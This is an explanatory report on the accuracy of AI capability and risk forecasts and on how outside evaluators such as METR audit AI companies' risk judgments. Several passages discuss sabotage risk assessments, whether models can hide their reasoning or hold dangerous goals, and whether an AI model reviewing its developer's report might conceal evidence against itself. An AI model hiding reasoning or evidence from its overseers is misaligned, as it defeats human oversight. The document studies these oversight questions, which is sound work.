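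The respondents' 30% forecast was wrong about what OpenAI would decide, but they may have been right about how much models could help novices make weapons. OpenAI had adopted the High rating only as a precaution, and Active Site's trial found no such help from models of the same summer. Epoch AI therefore reads too much into the forecast when it takes it as a sign that people underestimated the danger.

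Scoring also takes judgment when a milestone is loosely defined. Rethink Priorities scored a 2016 survey in which AI experts had predicted when AI would reach various milestones. The experts' Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when the scorer reconsidered only two of the milestones. Open Philanthropy analyzed another early tournament, in which the forecasting site Metaculus narrowly beat chance on AI questions and the biggest misses followed no clear pattern.

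### Developers who felt faster

People's reports about their own productivity are a different kind of estimate because they describe something the person has already experienced. These reports have been wrong in the opposite direction.

In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers to predict the result, and both groups expected savings of nearly 40%.

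That slowdown is not a reliable measure of AI's effect today. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

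METR (2026) considers even these results unreliable, and probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without it. If AI saves 60% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10% on the other half, the average saving is 35%. But if the developer withholds half of the tasks in the first group, the measured average falls to 27%. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made developers less willing to work without AI. It thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

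Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. They reported that AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR (2026) could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Looking back, respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first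 trial. The two groups did different work, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### From a faster researcher to faster progress

AI companies also ask their own staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of two Claude Opus models (16 for Opus 4.6), then polled 130 on Slack for Mythos. When METR investigated the company in autumn 2026, it reviewed employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, Lorica reports. But its public case that progress had roughly doubled rests mainly on the models' scores. This is reasonable, because even a perfectly accurate report of how much faster someone works is only indirect evidence of how fast models are improving.

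The first step is to convert the speed-up into a gain in value. Suppose a researcher using AI produces work in a 40-hour week that would have taken 120 hours without it, a threefold speed-up. Suppose also that 80 of those 120 hours would have gone into a dashboard that the researcher built only because AI made it easy, and that is worth a quarter as much per hour as the rest. The week's work is then worth 40 + 80/4 = 60 ordinary hours, which is only 1.5 times the value of a 40-hour week without AI.

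This problem is worst for time savings on tasks that people choose to give AI. In January 2026, an analysis of transcripts from seven METR staff found that AI had made such tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR (2026) treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, which its analyst thought was substantially lower.

To turn valuable work into better algorithms, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI does not automatically give them more of it. If work and computing power matter equally and computing power stays the same, 1.5 times as much work might speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.22, the square root of 1.5. If algorithms normally account for half of all progress and growth in training compute accounts for the other half and does not change, the overall pace rises to (1.22 + 1)/2 = 1.11, so the researcher's threefold speed-up leads to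 an 11% speed-up in model progress.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is reasonable to discount staff reports heavily. Yet anyone who did so in 2026 would probably have underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's central estimate was well above that range, even counting only the part of the speed-up it attributed to AI. A company can speed up for reasons its staff only partly see, even when they are wrong about their own productivity.

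METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Repeating the questions with the same people would also help, because a company could then compare their predictions for the next year with what they report a year later.

### Which way the errors run

Forecasts of AI's test scores have more often been too low than too high, and reports of personal benefit have probably been too high. Forecasts of wider effects have missed in both directions. The AI Digest's respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

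Famous AI predictions have tended to expect progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026, and only the one about a gold medal in mathematics had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest public predictions, so its 20% success rate applies to people seeking attention, not to experts in general.

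Selection also exaggerates how slow the more careful forecasts have been. If an expert predicts that AI will pass a test in 2030, the forecast can be shown to be too slow as soon as AI passes, perhaps in 2026, but it can't be shown to be too fast until 2030 is over. Suppose experts forecast that AI will reach 100 milestones in 2030, and half of the forecasts are too slow and half too fast. The only errors researchers could identify in 2026 would be forecasts that were too slow. The virology test and the programming problems both drew attention because AI succeeded earlier than forecast.

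The record is more balanced on questions with a fixed deadline, which avoid this problem. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament still clearly underestimated AI, but those in the 2025 survey did so only slightly. Forecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes, or the second group may have been people who already expected fast progress.

A company could still use these results if it treated different kinds of estimate separately. Its staff should probably expect the next model to score higher on benchmarks than they first guess. They should be more sceptical of their impressions of how much it helps people, whether their own engineers or novices in a laboratory. They can't reliably tell how large either adjustment should be, since the forecasts for a single year ranged from almost exact on FrontierMath to 20 points too low on Cybench.

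### Forecasts of actual harm

Almost none of the scored questions concern harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's forecasts of harm from May and June 2026, but nobody will be able to score most of them for years. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and if so, a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031. The median forecast for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

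A forecast of cybercrime losses will be among the first harm forecasts that can be checked against results. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. The 2026 total will be weak evidence of AI's effect, because it covers every kind of online fraud and the FBI cannot know what the losses would have been without AI.

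The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

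In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were about as divided over the danger as everyone else, so a good record of forecasting AI's test scores gives little guidance about whose estimates of catastrophic risk to trust.

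## How outsiders have reviewed these judgments, and what a full audit would need

Hardly anyone can yet tell how accurate a company's estimates of catastrophic risk are, so outsiders have mostly examined how the company reached them. An auditor can check whether the company followed its own procedure, whether its evidence supports its conclusion, and whether the people who made the judgment have been right before.

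A company can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. In 2024, Anthropic broke its procedure by finishing a round of tests three days late, although the delay improved the tests. An auditor who looked only at procedure would have objected to the delay but probably passed the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, which METR found to be weak evidence.

Procedure is the easiest thing to audit, because it mainly requires documents, dates and system settings. Such checks can still matter a great deal. Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' platforms for almost a year, and an auditor could have noticed by comparing the company's description of its safeguards with the actual settings.

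Most published reviews have examined evidence, and METR wrote most of the ones about Anthropic. No AI company appears to have published an audit of how often its own assessors turn out to be right.

### How METR rates a risk argument

METR grades the claims in a risk assessment one at a time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses three criteria:

- Adequacy of information: has the company explained its evidence clearly, or could it easily clear up doubts by sharing more?
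- Analytical rigor: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the company realistic about how strong its evidence is?
- Agreement: does METR think the claim is well supported, either by the report or by other evidence?

METR also grades each issue it finds by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim, but METR still accepts the conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the conclusion. For information and rigor, METR rates a claim "sufficient" if it has only minor issues, "non-critical" if it has a significant one, and "critical" if it has a critical one.

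The table shows METR's ratings of the main conclusion and the three general claims behind it.

| Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4 | Rigor | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying it adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
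| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

METR had reservations about two of the three general claims and still agreed with the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage. That was reasonable in 2025, but the same argument would not work for a model that can reliably complete long tasks.

Reviewers can accept a conclusion but reject the case for it if they rate the two separately. A single grade would hide one of those judgments. In May 2026, for example, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

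The severity grades are harder to interpret. In its May summary, METR called its main objections "significant", but also wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Under the 2025 definitions, an objection that overturns the conclusion is "critical". METR's grades fit those definitions only if the reviewer is allowed to rely on evidence that the company never cited. Readers would need a separate grade to know whether the company's own argument works.

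METR publishes one set of grades per review. If two of its teams graded the same report independently, readers could see how much the grades depend on the reviewer.

Companies can improve a report while METR is reviewing it. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Readers then see a stronger argument than the company originally made. In May 2026, METR published reviews of both the original and the expected revision, and told readers to rely on the first. An auditor of release decisions should do the same, because the original argument is closer to what the decision-makers saw.

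### What METR saw, and when

| What METR reviewed | Published | Timing | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Five months after Opus 4's release | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, one staff interview |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Weeks after release | Unredacted report and other materials |
| Automated research, February Risk Report | May 2026 | Three months after the report | The report and some non-public materials |
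| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Before release | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, brief access to the model |
| Misalignment, August Risk Report | October 2026 | Two months after the report | Anthropic's internal version |
| Automated research, August Risk Report | November 2026 | Twelve weeks after the report | Private version and extensive internal data |

Only one review in the table came before a release, and it was one of the most limited. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, relied mainly on information from Anthropic and called its assessment preliminary. The longer reviews could correct the public record and improve the next report, but they came too late to stop the release of any model they covered. This delay matters a lot if a model is much more capable than the last, though it may not matter much if each improvement is small.

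The 2025 review took ten weeks. METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability and that its written reasoning did not look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

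METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account did not differ substantially. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4. It acknowledged at the time that a developer determined to game the review could have done so.

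The turnaround was faster in 2026. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was dated 11 February and revised on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions on 12 March.

### Who controls the text

Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has varied. In 2025, Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information, as their nondisclosure agreement required, and changed nothing. It had more control over the Mythos 5.1 summary, which appeared in Anthropic's own system card. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

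In 2025, Anthropic also asked METR to assess the redactions in Anthropic's report. METR considered their scope, the company's stated reasons, the balance between commercial interests and transparency, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions reasonable. They were small, and the report marked each one where it occurred.

A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report instead of redacting it. The February 2026 Risk Report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, but gave readers only summaries of the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report contained no specific redactions to comment on, and that METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A reader who sees no redactions could easily assume that nothing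 important is missing.

METR had more control over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, without asking for their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR had to decide which of the companies' redactions were relevant enough to mention, which it called a subjective judgment. The report did not flag some redactions that removed interesting supporting details.

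The pilot also had a "silent exit option", apparently so that a company could withdraw without publicity. METR says its need for good working relationships with companies influenced this choice. The option probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it is a serious weakness in an audit. If ten companies joined, three got bad results and two of those three left silently, readers would see one bad result out of eight, or 13%, when the true share was 30%.

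### The high-access assessment

METR got much deeper access in its study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it saw data on unreleased models, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, or roughly 140 working days in total. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

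According to Brinsa, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them, even though these models made the acceleration look most convincing.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion about this, so nothing suggests Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But a company that can cancel part of an audit can avoid questions it expects to answer badly. METR at least disclosed the change.

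Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is much of what an outsider would need to judge whether Anthropic should have expected its progress to double.

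Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR objected that the public now had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because helping rivals go faster could increase the danger the assessment was about. But it would justify hiding almost any detailed evidence about the pace of AI research, and Anthropic, which decides what to hide, also benefits commercially from hiding it. Having a second, independent body read the full version would reduce this problem without helping rivals. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought the assessment was worth having even with them. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion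 that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would get the evidence to somebody the company did not choose.

Anthropic extended METR's access further while the high-access study was still under way. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members, who can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis. This arrangement could let reviewers find evidence they would not have known to ask for. It could also let them finish before a release, since they would already have access when testing began. However, the November assessment showed that a company may still be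 able to redact the reasons for a conclusion it cannot veto.

### What companies have to do

Anthropic's policy calls for an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether the company has followed its main procedures. The company also plans to have outsiders review its Risk Reports once it meets its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which it did in November. The two reviews complement each other, since a company could follow every procedure and still write a bad report.

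The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most specific rules on outside testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose a systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A company that cannot find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

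Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against general-purpose models since August 2026. The code mainly requires outsiders to evaluate the model, which a company could arrange without letting them see how its staff weighed the results.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any. An earlier version of the bill would have made annual independent audits compulsory from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. SB 53 also lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets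 or security, as long as it keeps the unredacted information for five years, so a later investigator should be able to find out what the company knew.

In 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cites the pledge as one reason for its new arrangement with METR. Work with evaluators can take very different forms. For example, METR spent ten days with Mythos 5.1 and eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

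### Standards and levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send a model questions. They distinguish it from "white-box" access to the model's weights and internal workings, and from "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

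Anyone auditing a judgment call mainly needs outside-the-box access. Access to the weights would help an auditor find out whether capability elicitation was adequate, but the auditor could not learn from the weights that five people had changed their survey answers. METR's high-access assessment was almost entirely outside-the-box, which suited a question about the pace of research. A review of whether a model is over a biological threshold would need both outside-the-box access and access to the weights.

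Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest involves a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Labels like these would help readers, who now have to search footnotes to learn how thorough a review was. METR's 2025 review, which METR said a determined developer could have gamed, would fall far short of the highest level.

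Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about auditing is premature. Financial auditors check standard claims using settled methods, but AI companies do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She thinks companies should publish more of their evidence, because the field cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to trust judgments they cannot inspect.

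This is a strong objection to any auditor who certifies that a model is safe. It applies less to an auditor who checks whether staff gave their estimates before a discussion, or whether the summary matches their answers. Such audits might also help produce the standards that Cotra finds missing, since they would show which methods of judgment lead to accurate predictions.

### Asking an AI model to review the report

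Mythos 5, the Claude model that checked Anthropic's August Risk Report, found passages that were too reassuring. A model can also read far more than a team of people in the same time. But if Claude models shared a tendency to hide something, a Claude reviewer might hide it too. Anthropic also chose the reviewer's instructions and decided what to do about its criticisms.

Companies could measure how well such a reviewer does routine checks. Suppose an outsider secretly plants 20 factual errors in a draft, and the model finds 16 of them, along with 12 genuine errors. If it finds genuine errors at the same 80% rate, the draft originally contained about 15, so about three remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so between one and nine genuine errors could remain. Planted errors may also be easier to find than subtle ones.

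This test would reveal little about whether the model would report evidence against itself. Giving the same documents to a rival company's model would help, although models from different companies often have similar training data and may share blind spots. An AI reviewer is probably most useful for finding passages that a human auditor should read.

### A record that outsiders could audit

The research on expert judgment suggests what a company should write down when it decides whether to release a model.

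| Entry | When staff make it | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question, the decision rule and what would change the verdict | Before testing | Whether the company changed its standard after seeing the results |
| Each assessor's private probability and reasons | Before discussion | How much the assessors disagreed at first |
| Revised probabilities and written dissent | After discussion | Why people changed their minds, and whether the approver saw the objections |
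| A second panel's estimates based on the same file | Before sign-off | How much the verdict depended on the choice of assessors |
| Predictions that events will soon settle | Before sign-off | Nothing yet |
| Outcomes and scores | Over the following months | How well calibrated the assessors were |

The question should be neutral and allow any percentage as an answer. A company could ask half the panel for the probability that the model is over the threshold and the other half for the probability that it is below. If the first group's average is 5% and the second group's is 85%, the answers imply risks of 5% and 15%. With large enough groups, a gap like that would mean the wording affected the result.

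Two of the entries resemble advice that METR gave Anthropic in 2025. METR asked the company to identify which evidence would have changed its conclusion if the results had been different, and recommended making more predictions about how models would perform. Both steps would make it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards.

The second panel is a small noise audit. Its members should see the evidence but not the first panel's estimates, to avoid anchoring. The predictions serve as seed questions.

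If a company does not want to publish this record on the day of a release, it could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that does not reveal its contents. Anyone who later receives the file can compute the code again, and the result would be different if even one character had changed. A hash cannot show that the record was honest or complete when the company made it, so an auditor would still have to talk to the people involved.

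### A worked example

Suppose a company has to decide whether a new model is over its biological threshold. It thinks a miss would do 24 times as much harm as a false alarm, so under the precautionary rule it should add stricter safeguards if the probability that the model is over the threshold is above 1/(1 + 24), or 4%. Before testing, the company writes down this limit and a rule that it will treat the model as over the threshold if two panels' average estimates fall on different sides of 4%.

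Seven employees read the test results and give private estimates. They then discuss the evidence and estimate again. A second panel of three employees from other teams and two outside biologists reads the same results separately.

| Panel | Estimates that the model is over the threshold | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First panel, before discussion | 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 8%, 20% | 5.1% |
| First panel, after discussion | 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 3%, 12% | 3.0% |
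| Second panel | 1%, 2%, 5%, 8%, 14% | 6.0% |

Without the second panel, the company would have ruled out that the model had reached the threshold. Its own rule now requires it to make a precautionary classification and add the safeguards. If the 12 people had been given the answer options from Anthropic's staff survey, all of them would have ticked "unlikely" and the company would have reported 0 out of 12.

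The first panel's average fell by two points during the discussion, and an auditor would want to know why. According to the written reasons, one member had pointed out a mistake in the model's best protocol that novices were unlikely to notice. That is a legitimate reason to lower an estimate. If the members had written only that the head of the team seemed confident, the auditor would need to give more weight to the first-round estimates.

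The person who still thought the chance was 12% wrote a dissent, pointing out that the trial had given novices two days, whereas a real attacker could spend months finding the mistake by trial and error. Without that person's estimate, the first panel's average would have been 1.5%, so its verdict depended heavily on who happened to be on it. The same is true of the second panel. The difference between the two averages is three percentage points with a standard error of about 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance. The company therefore has good reason not to trust a rule-out based on the first panel, even though it has no good reason to think the second is wiser.

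Using METR's method, the auditor might agree that the company should add safeguards but find a significant issue with the claim that novices would miss the mistake, because nobody had tested it. The company could give the flawed protocol to 20 novices for several weeks. Even if none found the mistake, up to 14% of similar novices might still find it, at 95% confidence, so a trial of this size could support the dissenter but not fully resolve the disagreement.

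Before sign-off, both panels also predict three events that will be settled within six months.

| Event | First panel | Second panel | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past the new filter within two weeks | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| A better scaffold raises the planning score by 10 points | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| A laboratory trial finds that the model doubles novices' success rate | 10% | 20% | No |

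The first panel's average Brier score is (0.64 + 0.49 + 0.01)/3 = 0.38, and the second panel's is (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.04)/3 = 0.15. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The first panel seems to have underestimated what people could get the model to do, which is a reason to check its other rule-outs more closely. But three events are far too few to establish that, and the first two may have had a common cause. After ten releases, the company would have 30 outcomes and would know much better whom to ask.

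### Cost and secrecy

If each of the 12 assessors in the example spends two days on the file, the panels take 24 working days in total, about a sixth of what METR spent on its high-access assessment. Neither amount of work is large for a company training frontier models. The bigger problems are that a second panel may delay a launch by a week or more and that few people are qualified to sit on it. A company could limit full records to close decisions, as long as it wrote down in advance what counted as close.

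Outside reviewers also create security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models from it in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. If each of five reviewing organisations had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. Companies can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on company hardware, as Anthropic now does with METR, but the company can then see what its auditors are looking at.

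Staff may also be reluctant to write down doubts that a court could read later. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. AI companies could protect staff from retaliation for a written dissent, but only legislators could limit its use in lawsuits. Such a limit would make it harder for victims to prove that a company had ignored a warning.

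### Auditors who depend on the company

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no money for its assessment, but it needs companies' cooperation to study unreleased models, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This was a sensible precaution, but such conflicts will be common in a field with so few experts. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a commercial partnership with the company to help businesses adopt Claude.

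An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter when auditors depend on the companies they audit. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported illegal levels of particulates at 7% of plants, while independent checks put the true figure at 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the law, and the factories cut their pollution.

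Regulators could pay AI auditors from a common fund and assign them to companies. Random assignment would achieve little while only a few organisations have the necessary skills, but a second auditor could recheck part of the first one's work. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where anyone with the right equipment could measure the smoke again, because two honest AI auditors could read the same file and disagree. A small difference between them would be weak evidence of bias, but an auditor who was consistently more lenient than others on the same files would deserve a closer look.

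### When the record becomes a ritual

The accountant Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations often respond to audits by producing whatever is easiest to audit, while their work hardly changes. Staff at AI companies could do the same by agreeing informally on their "private" estimates before writing them down, or by predicting only things they are already sure of.

Surgical checklists show how a good procedure can lose its effect. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at eight hospitals around the world when teams began using a 19-item checklist. When Ontario, Canada, required its hospitals to use checklists, nearly all of them reported doing so. But David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that the death rate at 101 of those hospitals fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Ontario's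 hospitals had less room to improve, but some teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt.

An auditor could look for similar signs at an AI company. If private estimates are nearly identical every time, people may be coordinating them. The auditor could also slip an old file, with the names removed, into a panel's cases to see whether it gets the same verdict twice, and count how often the record changes a decision. If one decision in five is close enough for a second panel to overturn it, the chance that none of 20 would change is about 1% (0.8²⁰). A company with 20 complete records and no changed decisions has probably either had unusually easy cases or stopped using the records to decide.
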